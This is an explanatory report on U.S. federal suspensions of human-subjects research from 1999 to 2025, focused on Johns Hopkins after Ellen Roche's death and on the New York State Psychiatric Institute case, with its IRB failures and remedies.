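| West Los Angeles veterans' hospital | March 22, 1999, OPRR, followed by the VA | Faults still uncorrected after about five years | OPRR: new enrollment in HHS-supported studies. VA: the whole research program | Boards restarted on April 19, 1999. Re-review of all projects was complete by February 2000 |
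| University of Illinois at Chicago | August 27, 1999, OPRR | Complaints by the head of the campus's own research protection office, then a site visit | Federally funded human research, with exceptions for data analysis and needed treatment | OPRR's successor lifted the restriction on July 18, 2000 |
| Six Colorado institutions sharing an IRB | September 13, 1999, FDA; then the university itself, after an OPRR letter of September 22 | Doubts about the IRB's compliance | FDA: certain projects. University: human research at all six | Re-review at the Denver VA hospital was complete by July 2000 |
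| Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) | December 17, 1999 (restriction) and January 11, 2000 (suspension), OPRR | A father's privacy complaint, then an investigation of the IRB | All human research | Suspension ended on January 31, 2000; the last restrictions ended on December 15 |
| University of Alabama at Birmingham | January 19, 2000, OPRR | Faults in protections; specific trigger unclear | Research under a restricted assurance; exact extent unclear | Unclear |
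| University of Oklahoma, Tulsa | June 29, 2000, OHRP | A nurse's complaint about a melanoma vaccine study | All federally funded human research | Unclear |

Colorado shows why lists of these suspensions differ. The FDA stopped only certain projects there, and the university suspended the rest itself after OPRR wrote to it. Colorado therefore belongs in a count of places where nearly all human research stopped, but not in a count of federal orders against whole institutions.

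The lengths of the suspensions are not comparable either. OPRR lifted VCU's suspension after 20 days, but its terms kept most studies closed. VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA* explains that an outside board, the Western Institutional Review Board, took over and had to review existing studies again before they could resume. In December 2000, about 1,100 protocols had approval and roughly 100 were still waiting for their second review. At West Los Angeles, 153 of the 352 human studies had resumed when California Healthline's *L.A. VA Hospital* reported on the program's recovery. Illinois remained under restriction for almost 11 months, but its president told the trustees at the start that a third of the projects would continue uninterrupted because the researchers were only analyzing data.

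A fast restart could also be premature. GAO criticized the VA for letting the West Los Angeles boards resume work after four weeks, when they still had no approved written procedures and relied on untrained staff. The safety monitoring board that OPRR had demanded in 1994 did not get approved operating procedures until February 2000.

Insiders prompted at least two of the suspensions. At Illinois, the head of the campus office responsible for protecting research participants complained to the federal government after raising the matter internally. A consultant had also warned that research might proceed without IRB approval. According to the president's summary for the trustees, federal officials found that senior campus officials had known of omissions and done nothing. The trustees agreed at the same meeting that the chancellor's contract should not be renewed. In Tulsa, the nurse who coordinated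 the vaccine study contacted OHRP on June 12, 2000, and the suspension followed 17 days later. Both cases fit the idea that a federal sanction gives bargaining power to staff whose leaders have ignored them.

According to The Scientist's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront*, the VCU complaint came from a father who said a genetics study had invaded his family's privacy by asking his daughter about her relatives. Investigators then examined the IRB, and the suspension was based on administrative failures there.

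No death is documented as the trigger for any of these suspensions. Officials at Duke, West Los Angeles and Illinois said they knew of no harm to participants, and VCU reported that OPRR had identified none. These statements deserve some caution, because the institutions had reputations to defend and poor oversight makes injuries harder to find. In the Tulsa case, by contrast, NPR's *Human Clinical Trials Suspended* (2000) reported the government's position that researchers and the oversight board had endangered patients in a cancer study.

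### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known research death of the period led to a narrower federal response. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form of a liver disorder that prevents the body from processing ammonia. He joined a University of Pennsylvania trial of a gene therapy intended for infants with the severe form. On September 13, 1999, researchers injected him with a virus carrying a corrected gene, and he died four days later.

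FDA investigators concluded that the University of Pennsylvania team had included Jesse Gelsinger in its gene therapy trial despite ammonia levels that should have ruled him out. The university had not reported serious side effects in two patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The university disputed the findings. Penn and Children's National Medical Center later each agreed to pay the government more than $500,000.

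The FDA concentrated on James Wilson, one of the trial's investigators, and his Institute for Human Gene Therapy at Penn. Its staff inspected records at the institute between November 30, 1999, and January 19, 2000. The FDA (2000) then wrote to Wilson about allegations that he had failed in his responsibilities. In a second letter, the FDA (2002) accused him of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations" and said this was a basis for withdrawing his eligibility to receive experimental drugs.

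The FDA's action at Penn did not depend on the university's assurance, and it did not affect researchers elsewhere in the university, such as psychologists or heart surgeons. OPRR had temporarily barred Duke from enrolling anyone in federally supported studies, although no one was known to have been injured there. The actions differed because the FDA was examining whether an investigator had broken the rules in testing a particular product, while OPRR was examining whether an institution's system of review worked.

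OPRR had already acted against Rush, West Los Angeles, Duke and Illinois when Gelsinger died, so his death could not have started the wave of suspensions, though it probably helped to keep up the pressure. By April 2000 the HHS Office of Inspector General had described the case as a catalyst for new safeguards, including a requirement that sponsors of gene transfer trials send the FDA their plans for monitoring safety. Most other clinical trials did not have this requirement.

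### The misplaced Johns Hopkins death

A popular account, a 2023 book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a different cause for the crackdown. It dates the death of a volunteer in a Johns Hopkins asthma study to 1998. According to the review, members of Congress then berated Ellis, who responded by closing every study at Hopkins to look tough.

The volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in June 2001. PBS's *Research Halt* connects the Hopkins suspension to her death, and PBS (2001) dates OHRP's letter of findings to July 19 of that year. By then OHRP had replaced OPRR, and Ellis was no longer in charge. The inspector general's report on overloaded review boards had prompted Congress's interest in 1998.

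Duke had no known injuries and lost its assurance because it was slow to fix its review board. Other universities therefore had a reason to check their minutes, board membership and unanswered federal letters, even if nothing had gone wrong in their clinics. The mistaken claim that a death set off the crackdown would suggest instead that an institution with a good safety record was fairly secure.

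### Signs of a response elsewhere

The inspector general's office believed that many institutions had drawn that lesson. It described a "sentinel effect" from the suspensions, citing expressions of concern in *Science*, *The New York Times* and other publications. Attendance at the annual meeting of Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research, a professional association, rose from about 900 in 1998 to 1,300 in 1999. The first panel included the director of research affairs from Rush, who spoke on the ten most common compliance problems and how to avoid them. The Illinois trustees also discussed how Rush had recovered through visits to Washington, staff changes, training and a consultant.

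This is decent evidence that news of the suspensions spread and that institutions used the information. The inspector general's office acknowledged that it could not determine precisely how fully the research community had responded. High conference attendance is little evidence of what happens when a researcher asks a patient to sign a consent form. The causes are also hard to separate, since the 1998 report, the suspensions, Gelsinger's death and several congressional hearings all fell within about two years. An administrator who improved a review board in early 2000 could have been reacting to any of them.

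A suspension's wider effects are easier to trace at the VA, because one headquarters was responsible for both the suspended hospital and many others. In July 1998, headquarters drew up a plan to reorganize research, but according to GAO it began systemwide changes only after OPRR acted against West Los Angeles. Until then, it had not known that each of its facilities needed a written assurance. In May 1999 it started discussing the protection of participants in regular calls with research chiefs, and in October it sent hospitals specific steps to take. It also set up a new office to monitor compliance. Given this timing, the suspension likely prompted at least some of these changes.

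Between June 1999 and August 2000, GAO examined eight VA medical centers not affected by sanctions and found problems with consent forms at all of them. Of 138 IRB-approved forms, 60% were incomplete or unclear on points that the rules required them to cover. One form, for a study of Agent Orange, did not mention that researchers would draw blood. GAO had no comparable sample from before March 1999, so its figures cannot show whether the forms had improved or worsened.

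## Johns Hopkins in July 2001

About a year after the Tulsa suspension, OHRP stopped federally supported human research at Johns Hopkins, whose medical school received more NIH money than any other. OHRP investigated Hopkins because a participant had died, but it based the order mostly on the files and tape recordings of Hopkins's review boards.

### Ellen Roche and the hexamethonium study

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at Hopkins's asthma and allergy center. She volunteered for an NIH-funded study, led by Alkis Togias, of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The researchers asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, a drug that doctors had once given by mouth or into a vein for high blood pressure. The volunteers could expect no medical benefit.

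The first volunteer inhaled hexamethonium on April 23, 2001, and had a persistent cough from April 25 to May 3, according to FDA inspectors. She was also short of breath, and her lung function fell. Togias did not tell the IRB. According to Relias Media's *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded*, he later told the inspectors that he had attributed the cough to a respiratory illness going around the campus. The team gave the drug to another volunteer before the first had recovered.

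Roche was the third and last person to receive the drug. *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002), an article in the Hopkins student newspaper, reported that she entered intensive care on May 9, five days after inhaling it. She died on June 2. By these dates, the first volunteer's cough began nine days before Roche's dose, so a prompt report would have given the board time to stop the study.

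In its letter of July 19, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the IRB at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had obtained published work linking hexamethonium to lung damage before the IRB approved the study. OHRP said routine database searches and recent textbooks on lung disease would have turned it up. Togias had reviewed the literature but missed this work.

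The safety evidence Togias found was thin. Edward Miller, the dean of the medical school, told PBS that researchers at four institutions had given the drug to 20 volunteers in lung studies. Even if all 20 had stayed well, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because a drug that makes one person in seven ill still has about a 5% chance of harming none of 20 people. They may not all have stayed well. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins* reported that two volunteers had become ill in a 1978 study, one of them seriously, and that the researchers had left this out of their results. Togias had cited that study as his main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses. A better literature search could have found the older reports of lung damage, though not the unpublished illnesses.

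The hexamethonium came from a chemical supplier and was labeled for laboratory use only. The board did not know this when it approved the study. The FDA had never approved the drug in inhaled form, and Togias had not filed the application that the FDA requires before researchers test an unapproved drug on people. Hopkins replied that Togias and the board had both thought the application unnecessary, because the study was examining how the body works, not testing a treatment.

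Togias's team also departed from the approved protocol without asking the board. It dissolved the drug in a different liquid, and from the second volunteer onward it added sodium bicarbonate to make the solution less acidic. The FDA found no record of how much sodium bicarbonate the team added. Hopkins said the researchers had altered the solution for the volunteers' comfort. They also changed the device that delivered the mist, and they skipped a test for bacterial contamination that the protocol required before each dose. OHRP did not say that any of these changes caused the death.

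The consent form did not mention possible lung damage. It called hexamethonium a "medication" and said that doctors had used it during surgery, but it did not say that inhaling it was experimental.

FDA inspectors who read the Bayview board's papers found that two members had asked in writing about the drug's regulatory status. Another had asked when the manufacturer made it and how the researchers would check its strength if it was old, and one had questioned the dose. The inspectors found no record that anyone sent these questions to Togias in writing, although the board's procedures called for that. Six members had noted that they never received the proposed consent form.

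### From one study to the whole institution

Five OHRP staff visited Hopkins from July 16 to 18 with three outside consultants and someone from the FDA. They interviewed investigators, officials, the three IRB chairs and 21 board members. They read files on more than 60 protocols and all the minutes they could get since 1998, and listened to recordings of two recent board meetings. On July 19, OHRP delivered an 11-page letter with 31 numbered points, only seven of which concerned the asthma study.

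| Points | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The asthma study | Risks not minimized, unapproved changes, unreported symptoms, faulty consent form |
| 8–12 | Major findings about the boards | No individual review of most studies at meetings, missing minutes, too little information on some studies |
| 13–28 | Additional findings and concerns | Members reviewing studies in which they had an interest, approval letters sent before the board had checked revisions, overloaded boards, too few staff |
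| 29–31 | Guidance | Recording why a study qualified for simplified review, and how soon the board should look at it again |

The eighth point was the most damaging. Federal rules let one or two experienced reviewers approve certain low-risk studies, a procedure called expedited review. A board must consider everything else at a convened meeting, with a majority of members present, including at least one nonscientist. OHRP found that the Hopkins boards did not do this for most new studies. Small subcommittees decided beforehand, and the full board then approved their decisions without presenting or discussing most protocols individually. In its ninth point, OHRP found much the same problem with the boards' reviews of studies already under way.

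FDA inspectors found that a medical school board approved 26 protocols in a single vote in December 2000 after discussing three of them. They also found that 12 members at a Bayview meeting in January 2000 approved 41 items at once, including new studies, renewals and amendments. The minutes included a discussion of one study that was not on the tape of the meeting.

Workload probably explains part of this. The medical school's two boards had met 21 times since October 2000, a rate of about 27 times a year. If they had needed to give 1,000 studies a full review each year (an invented figure, but modest for an institution with 2,400 studies), they would have had to review about 38 at each meeting, which would take more than six hours at ten minutes a study. OHRP also suspected overload, and wrote that so much research warranted more than two working boards.

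Minutes did not yet exist for 18 of those 21 meetings. Miller dismissed this as a complaint about how long it took to type them up. OHRP later conceded that the regulations set no deadline for minutes, but considered a backlog of more than nine months unacceptable. The missing minutes also made the main finding harder to rebut.

Five of the 31 points repeated advice that OHRP had given Hopkins in a letter on October 3, 2000. The advice was to review ongoing studies properly, send members with a conflict of interest out of the room, add missing items to consent forms, record the grounds for expedited review, and decide which risky studies needed review more than once a year.

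Miller said that Hopkins responded to the earlier warning by setting up a second IRB and sent OHRP a report on December 28. OHRP had not replied when Roche died five months later. It later said that the matter was still open, and that only the site visit had revealed how rarely full boards discussed new studies. But it acknowledged that the December report and Hopkins's written policies seemed to show deficiencies in the review of ongoing studies. OHRP therefore had some of the evidence for its ninth point for more than six months before it acted.

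In the same letter, OHRP described the boards' chairs, members and staff as sincerely committed to protecting participants, and said that investigators respected the review process. But it was also concerned that chairs and members lacked a detailed understanding of the regulations. The Bayview members who asked about the drug were conscientious, but their questions could get lost in the review system.

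### The terms of the order

OHRP suspended Multiple Project Assurance M-1011, effective immediately. The terms were as follows:

1. **Institutions.** Seven had signed this assurance: the schools of medicine and nursing, Johns Hopkins Hospital, Bayview, the Kennedy Krieger Institute, the Applied Physics Laboratory and a federal aging research center on the Bayview campus.
2. **Studies.** All federally supported human research at the seven had to stop.
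3. **New participants.** Enrollment had to cease at once. OHRP could approve exceptions in advance for extraordinary cases, and expected few requests.
4. **People already enrolled.** They could continue only where that was in their own best interests.
5. **Restarting.** Nothing could resume until OHRP reinstated the assurance or approved another one that applied.
6. **Conditions.** Hopkins had to submit acceptable plans to fix every deficiency, to restructure its system with more boards and more chairs, and to train all board members, staff and investigators. The first plan had to provide for full-board review of every study that did not qualify for expedited review.
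7. **Records.** By August 10, Hopkins had to list every suspended study and explain how it had decided which enrolled participants could continue.

The order left out the School of Public Health and the Homewood campus. Homewood was excluded because its research came under a different assurance, M-1091, not because that research was judged safer. OHRP later also found problems at Homewood, in a study of an experimental oral cancer treatment in India. In November 2002, OHRP accepted the university's corrective actions, which included an arrangement to send Homewood's clinical studies to the medical school's review committee.

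The order also did not cover privately funded studies, but according to Bren (2001) in the FDA's consumer magazine, Hopkins agreed to suspend those that the FDA regulated.

As at Duke, an acceptable plan was enough to end the suspension, so a university with enough staff and lawyers could meet the conditions over a weekend.

### Hopkins's protest and the agency's case

The order covered about 2,400 studies with about 15,000 participants. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, a digest of the next day's newspapers, reported that the medical school received $277 million a year from NIH for human research.

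Hopkins had admitted serious faults in the asthma study. Its internal committee, which reported to OHRP on July 13, concluded that the board had too little evidence to be confident that inhaled hexamethonium was safe. It also said that the board should not have approved the consent form, and that hexamethonium most likely caused Roche's death. *Hospital halts research after volunteer’s death* (2001) identifies the committee's chair as Lewis Becker, who also chaired one of the medical school's IRBs. This made him an awkward choice to lead an inquiry into the review system, although a different board had approved the study and the committee criticized that board.

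The university called the wider suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", and Miller called it "draconian". Miller said that Hopkins had run clinical trials for over a century and that only one healthy volunteer had died. The university also warned that the suspension could endanger patients in its trials.

That warning was weak for people already enrolled, because the order let them stay in a trial when that was best for them. Doctors at Hopkins could make that decision themselves, for a whole trial at once if they wished. The danger was more realistic for patients who were about to join a trial and had no other treatment left. Miller's safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Deaths among healthy volunteers are so rare that a hospital that reviewed research poorly could go decades without one, and the boards had not reliably collected the reports of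 lesser harm that would give an earlier warning.

Bill Hall, a spokesman for OHRP, answered that the agency had found serious problems and that the case was "about protecting people's lives". Ernest Prentice, a University of Nebraska official who had also worked as an OHRP consultant, explained on PBS that an allegation about one study leads the agency to examine the institution's whole system. He said that system was the reason for the shutdown at Hopkins. He had been on ten such visits to institutions, and two had ended in shutdowns.

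OHRP had a strong argument for suspending more than the asthma study. If most new studies had skipped a proper review, nobody could tell from the records which of them carried a similar risk. The argument for suspending all research was weaker. OHRP could have exempted the two groups of lower-risk or properly reviewed studies that it let resume three days later. It also issued the order the day after the site visit, before Hopkins could respond to the new findings.

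Maryland's two senators, Paul Sarbanes and Barbara Mikulski, asked the HHS secretary, Tommy Thompson, to hold off until Hopkins could explain itself. Miller, who also contacted Thompson, said that Thompson replied the next morning and that OHRP and Hopkins then began working on a plan together. Thompson did not block the order, but this pressure may have shortened the suspension.

### What resumed in July and what did not

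Accounts differ on when research restarted. *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001) gives July 21, Emory Report (2001) gives July 24, and Gitlin wrote that the suspension was partly lifted after five days. OHRP's reinstatement letter is dated Sunday, July 22, and responds to a plan Hopkins had sent the day before. PBS reported that the letter reached the university on Monday morning. The full suspension therefore lasted three days by the dates on the letters, or four days if counted until the reinstatement letter arrived.

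OHRP reinstated the assurance but restricted it in the same letter. Studies could resume immediately if they qualified for expedited review and had properly received it. So could studies that a full board had reviewed individually at a meeting within the past year, if the minutes showed a substantive review and a separate vote. Studies did not meet this second standard if the board had voted on 26 protocols at once or had never written the minutes.

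According to reports at the time, about 750 studies, less than a third of the total, could resume at once. The others stayed closed to new participants until a full board reviewed them again. The restriction also covered privately funded studies under the same assurance.

Elaine Freeman, a Hopkins communications director, told PR News that the shutdown lasted only about 72 hours, but "a whole cascade of follow-up" came after it (*Hopkins Death Triggers Institutional Crisis*).

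### Thirteen months of repairs

The boards began reviewing studies again on July 21, before OHRP had accepted the plan, and the medical school's boards met on nearly every working day for the rest of the month. OHRP read the minutes and was not satisfied. In a letter of October 3, 2001, it described reviews in which the boards followed the new procedure but still missed important problems:

- An investigator told a board that it did not have the whole protocol. A member of the board thought that the study's consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix". The board approved the study.
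- Another investigator, who was not a board member, added a study to the end of the agenda. He seemed to be the only person who had read the documents, and he presented the study to the board himself. The board approved it.
- A board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist in the room, although the chair said that he wished one were there.
- A study of cocaine craving offered $600 to $700 for two to four days. The board said little about whether such a sum might put undue pressure on people who used drugs.

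OHRP also thought chairs dominated many of the discussions. It was particularly troubled by a hormone study that a medical school board had reviewed on July 30 and 31. The consent form left out several of the tests participants would undergo. It listed nausea, dizziness and warmth as side effects, but not irregular heartbeat or severe allergic reactions. The board asked for no changes. Hopkins revised the form only after OHRP complained on August 10.

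Hopkins had improved in other respects. OHRP singled out the Bayview board, which had approved the hexamethonium study, for praise for the quality of its new reviews. The minutes now generally met the regulations, though some still recorded votes only as "unanimous". Hopkins had gone from almost no minutes to word-for-word transcripts, and OHRP suggested that it consider a less laborious method. OHRP also let the university report quarterly instead of monthly, but still wanted an account of progress on the suspended studies by November 30, more than four months after the supposed restart.

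Hopkins added boards quickly. The October count below comes from the board chairs to whom OHRP sent copies of its letter.

| Date | Medical school boards | Bayview boards |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2001 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan of July 21, 2001 | 3 | 1 |
| October 2001 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2002 | 4 | 1 |

If the 2,400 studies had been spread evenly, the average load would have fallen from 800 per board to 480 by August 2002.

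OHRP returned on June 6, 2002, and met more than 25 members of the medical school's boards. On August 23, 400 days after the suspension, it lifted the restriction and described the system as "markedly enhanced". Hopkins had created the post of vice dean for clinical investigation, a regulatory affairs group, and a team to support the IRBs. It had also hired more staff, trained board members and investigators, and written new procedures for meetings and records. In its letter, OHRP did not say how many people Hopkins had hired or how much it had spent.

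In February 2002, OHRP addressed an older problem with a consent form for a study of patients on breathing machines. It noted that Hopkins had already corrected its consent procedures in response to the July letter. The FDA sent Togias a warning letter on March 31, 2003, nearly two years after Roche's death.

### How much the suspension itself explains

At $277 million a year, Hopkins stood to lose only about $2.3 million in three days, which is too little to explain the reforms. It more likely made them because it feared the order would continue. On July 20 nobody at Hopkins knew that the order would end on Sunday, and Miller's staff were working into the night on a plan.

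The timing partly supports this explanation. The October 2000 letter led to one additional board and a written reply. Two days after the suspension, Hopkins had a plan covering all 31 points, and within eleven weeks it had doubled the number of boards from three to six. But the July letter was far more detailed and severe than the October one, and it came after a death. A letter with the same findings and no suspension might have led to many of the same changes.

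Some changes began before the order. After the FDA inspected Togias's study in June, the IRB put a hold on studies using drugs without FDA clearance until it had consulted the agency. The Washington Post reported the day after the suspension that Hopkins had already created a third medical school board, although OHRP still called it a proposal two days later. Hopkins also arranged an external review, due to begin on the evening of July 22. OHRP accepted the university's plan that day, so the outside reviewers could not have shaped it.

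One reform clearly owes more to Roche's death than to OHRP's 31 points, none of which mentioned the recruitment of employees. Early in 2002 the provost, Steven Knapp, appointed a four-member committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, to study how Hopkins recruited its own employees and students as participants. Michael McCloskey, a committee member, worried that an employee might feel unable to refuse to join a supervisor's study. He told Gitlin that the death had made the university aware of issues it had not been thinking about.

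The new boards, the training and the individual votes, by contrast, closely match what OHRP demanded. This is consistent with Hopkins spending in response to the crisis and with its using OHRP's letter as a list of repairs, and neither explanation requires a long suspension. After July 22, the restriction kept Hopkins under pressure, since each remaining study had to pass a proper review before it could enroll anyone. OHRP could also read the minutes of those reviews and object, as it did in October.

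One comment suggests that the case also affected researchers the suspension didn't cover. Howard Egeth, a psychology professor on the Homewood campus, said that researchers there were "just more careful about things like consent forms and following procedures". Homewood had lost no research time, but its researchers had seen the news about the case.

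## New York State Psychiatric Institute, 2021 to 2025

OHRP waited 567 days after its site visit to the New York State Psychiatric Institute, a state research center in New York City with close ties to Columbia University, before it ordered research there to stop. At Johns Hopkins, it had suspended research the day after its site visit ended. OHRP took another 567 days to lift the New York order. It published three letters about the case. The fullest, OHRP's *June 23, 2023* (2023), imposed the restriction.

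### A step missing from the protocol

The study that led to the order tested levodopa (L-DOPA), a drug for Parkinson's disease, on people aged 59 or older who had depression and whose thinking or walking had slowed. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH, paid for it. The investigator was Bret Rutherford, a psychiatrist at the institute and at Columbia. The study was to randomly assign 90 people to eight weeks of L-DOPA or a placebo, without the participants or the study team knowing who was taking which. The IRB-approved protocol excluded anyone taking medication for depression.

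One participant was taking antidepressants and mood stabilizers when they signed the consent form. The study team weaned this person off the antidepressants, waited three weeks for the drugs to leave the body, and then started the placebo. The participant died by suicide. The IRB received notice of the death on July 26, 2021.

Neither the approved protocol nor the consent form mentioned tapering, which means gradually taking someone off a drug, so the board had never weighed its risks and the form did not disclose them. Stopping antidepressants can increase the risk of suicide, and this participant then received no active drug to replace the old ones. OHRP did not claim that the taper caused the death, which would be hard to establish for anyone with depression, and the violation would have been the same if the participant had lived. In all, the team had tapered ten participants who would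 otherwise have been ineligible.

Rutherford told NIMH that the taper was "standard procedure for all studies" at his clinic, that he had discussed it in his grant application, and that someone had accidentally left it out of the protocol summary. An audit later found the same gap in another of the institute's depression studies, where the grant application described a taper and the approved protocol did not. A reviewer who compared the two documents could have caught the missing step. In 1998, federal officials had pressed Duke to have its board read complete grant applications, which Duke's leaders called a waste of time.

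### How the inquiry widened

The institute reported the death to OHRP on August 23, 2021, but did not mention the tapers. OHRP's timeline shows no action by the office for the next nine weeks. Meanwhile, NIMH staff read the protocol and consent form, found no taper in either, and asked the institute for more information. On October 26 they told OHRP that the institute's report might lack important details. OHRP agreed to a joint site visit on October 28, and NIMH suspended research under three other grants on October 29. By late November the IRB had suspended five of Rutherford's studies.

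It was the funder that noticed the problem. OHRP receives hundreds of incident reports a year and depends on institutions to describe each incident fully.

The visit lasted from November 29 to December 3. A member of the research team who enrolled people in the L-DOPA study said they had not known that the consent form omitted the risks of a taper and the exclusion of people on depression medication. The team also seemed unaware that some people it was enrolling did not meet the protocol's entry criteria. Board members and researchers seemed confused about whether investigators could change participants' medication without describing this in the protocol.

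The most damaging evidence against the board came from another of Rutherford's studies. The board had asked Rutherford's team to add a taper to both the protocol and the consent form. The team added it only to the protocol, and the board approved the form anyway. The form still lacked the taper when the board approved it again at three later reviews between October 2020 and April 2021.

The visitors also heard that the board had fewer analysts than before, that its director was doing work that two directors used to share, and that too few people monitored the riskier studies. The official responsible for the assurance had the authority to ask for more staff but, in OHRP's view, knew too little about the board's workload to see the need.

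On December 15, 2021, OHRP extended the inquiry to every HHS-funded study at the institute. From then on, auditors supplied much of the evidence. NIMH's auditors examined the files of 45 of the 46 people enrolled in the L-DOPA study (the other had withdrawn) and could confirm eligibility for only four. The study's entry rules were there partly for safety. Some of the other 41 may have met them but had poor records.

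In early 2022, the institute's own audits found unapproved tapers in two more studies. That April, NIH required an outside audit of all the research it funded there. Between June 2022 and May 2023, the institute reported violations in four studies run by four different investigators. Investigators had enrolled people who were ineligible or whose eligibility nobody could confirm, or had failed to carry out safeguards the board required.

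### Nearly two years before the order

| Date | Step | Days since the IRB learned of the death |
|---|---|---|
| August 23, 2021 | The institute reports the death to OHRP | 28 |
| October 26, 2021 | NIMH tells OHRP of its doubts | 92 |
| December 3, 2021 | The site visit ends | 130 |
| June 12, 2023 | The institute pauses all its human research | 686 |
| June 23, 2023 | OHRP restricts the assurance | 697 |
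| October 15, 2024 | OHRP sets out its conditions for lifting the restriction | 1,177 |
| January 10, 2025 | OHRP lifts the restriction | 1,264 |
| April 17, 2025 | OHRP closes the investigation | 1,361 |

The incomplete report caused about two months of the delay. Most of the delay came after the site visit, and part of that is understandable. By then the IRB had suspended Rutherford's studies, which stopped the danger OHRP knew most about. The evidence against other investigators arrived slowly, and the most recent reports OHRP cited were from May and June 2023. In a draft safety plan dated June 5, 2023, the institute acknowledged "significant deficiencies" in how it protected participants.

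But OHRP already had serious evidence against the board in December 2021. At Hopkins, where the boards' failures were worse, OHRP had treated them as reason enough to stop nearly all human research. Early in 2022, it could have ordered a partial restriction at the institute, covering only studies that changed participants' medication. Instead the institute's other investigators kept working for another 18 months, and in June 2023 OHRP believed that several of them were still departing from their protocols.

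OHRP may simply have worked this slowly by then. It visited New York University's medical school in 2015 over psychiatric research, including brain-imaging studies of anorexia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Its determination letter, *March 21, 2022* (2022), came more than six years later.

### The pause and the federal order

On June 12, 2023, before OHRP suspended research there, the institute told investigators to pause all human research, whoever paid for it, except where continuing was in a participant's best interest. In a statement to Inside Higher Ed, the institute called the pause voluntary. No order required it at the time, but it came 18 months into a federal investigation and a week after the draft safety plan. Rutherford had resigned on June 1.

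OHRP's order of June 23 covered only HHS-supported research, all of which the institute had already paused. The institute could have ended its own pause at any time, but after the order it needed OHRP's agreement to resume federally supported research. NIH soon suspended all its grants for human research there, according to a report by the health news outlet STAT that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted.

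OHRP attached eight requirements to the restriction. The institute had to list the affected studies, justify letting any participant continue, and arrange care for people whose studies had stopped. It had to tell both groups what had happened, so that those who were continuing could choose to leave. OHRP also asked whether the institute had considered telling people that it had enrolled them in studies they did not qualify for. The institute also had to notify other federal funders of the restriction.

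The remaining two requirements were much harder to meet. The institute needed a plan for restarting studies, and the plan had to include some form of outside review. Outsiders also had to assess the institute's whole system for protecting participants, including staffing, board membership and training.

The stoppage also affected research unrelated to antidepressants. In PaidTrials' copy of a trial-registry entry, *Air Pollution and Development in the Boricua Youth Study*, the researchers reported that the institute's site had been on hold since June 2023.

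### Why lifting it took eighteen months

Comparing the institute's 567 days with four at Duke and three at Hopkins is misleading, because OHRP kept some restriction in place at Hopkins for 400 days. The main difference is that OHRP let part of the research at Hopkins resume almost at once in return for an acceptable plan, while it told the institute that it would modify or remove the restriction when the institute had "fully executed" the required actions.

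There was good reason to be stricter with the institute than with Hopkins. At Hopkins the main failure was in the boards' reviews, so OHRP could safely release studies whose files showed a proper review. At the institute, investigators had departed from what the board approved, so a sound approval on file gave little assurance about what happened to participants, and someone had to check how the researchers worked.

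OHRP took 480 days to set out the conditions for lifting the restriction, in a letter of October 15, 2024. It met the institute's leaders on November 4 and lifted the restriction 87 days after the letter. OHRP has not explained publicly how much of the 480 days the institute spent fixing problems and how much OHRP spent reviewing the fixes.

Changes in leadership may have slowed the repairs. An interim director stepped down in July 2023, a month after the order. The next permanent director, due to start in August 2024, was Joshua Gordon, who had been running NIMH, according to The Transmitter's *FDA describes ‘objectionable conditions’ at New York State Psychiatric Institute*. NIMH was the agency that first doubted the institute's account of the death.

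### Findings against the board and the investigator

Two other federal offices published findings while the restriction was in force. FDA inspectors examined the board's records in January and February 2023, and the agency sent a warning letter, *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), more than a year later. The board had never reported the suicide to the FDA, although its written procedures called for it to do so. It had left investigators to inform the FDA while it dealt with OHRP. It had also failed to promptly report three cases of serious noncompliance and its July 2022 suspension of a study.

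The FDA also found that the board had reviewed ten protocols without the nonscientist needed for a quorum. At a meeting in June 2019, the nonscientist left at 1 p.m., and the board reviewed the protocols in the next 75 minutes. To address this, the board proposed printing nonscientists' names in bold on its roster. The FDA replied that it could not judge this remedy without more detail on how the board would maintain it. The failure to report was more serious, because the FDA regulates drug studies and was not told of a death in one.

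In a separate letter to Rutherford, also dated March 21, 2024, the FDA identified nine participants for whom he had not followed the approved rules on tapering and on the drug-free period afterwards. The letter concerned more than one protocol, which may explain why it cites tapering rules when OHRP found that the L-DOPA protocol had no taper. Officials at the institute had concluded that none of the nine came to harm, though they were judging their own institution. Rutherford admitted insufficient oversight but argued that the drug-free period was mainly meant to keep the data valid. The FDA replied that the period also protected participants.

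The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service, reviewed Rutherford's publications. According to ORI's *Case Summary*, Rutherford recklessly and falsely reported in five papers that every participant had met the entry criteria. As many as 45 had been taking drugs that should have excluded them. In one paper, 30 of the 108 participants had been taking such drugs. The papers also didn't report that as many as 40 people had had their medication tapered.

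Three of the papers have since been retracted and two corrected, according to The Transmitter's *Former Columbia University psychiatrist committed research misconduct, says federal watchdog*. Rutherford agreed to a three-year exclusion from federal funding, starting September 27, 2024, followed by three years of supervised research. Some participants therefore took a risk that no board had approved, for results that other scientists can no longer use.

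### Outside boards, outside monitors

The institute could restart research only under new checks, which OHRP described in a January 10, 2025 letter posted by HHS. The institute agreed to send its existing studies to one or more outside IRBs while it rebuilt its own IRB, which would not review new protocols during that time. It hired an outside firm, the Research Compliance Entity, to audit the program. A second outside body, the Human Subjects Research Governance Board, would decide whether each study could begin recruiting.

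| Visit | Who conducts it | What they check | Who reviews the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone enrolls | Institute staff, with help from the consulting firm Advarra | Whether the team's plans match the approved protocol, and whether it has fixed earlier faults | Governance Board, which must approve it before recruitment |
| After the first participant enrolls | Institute staff and an outside monitor | Consent and eligibility | Research Compliance Entity |
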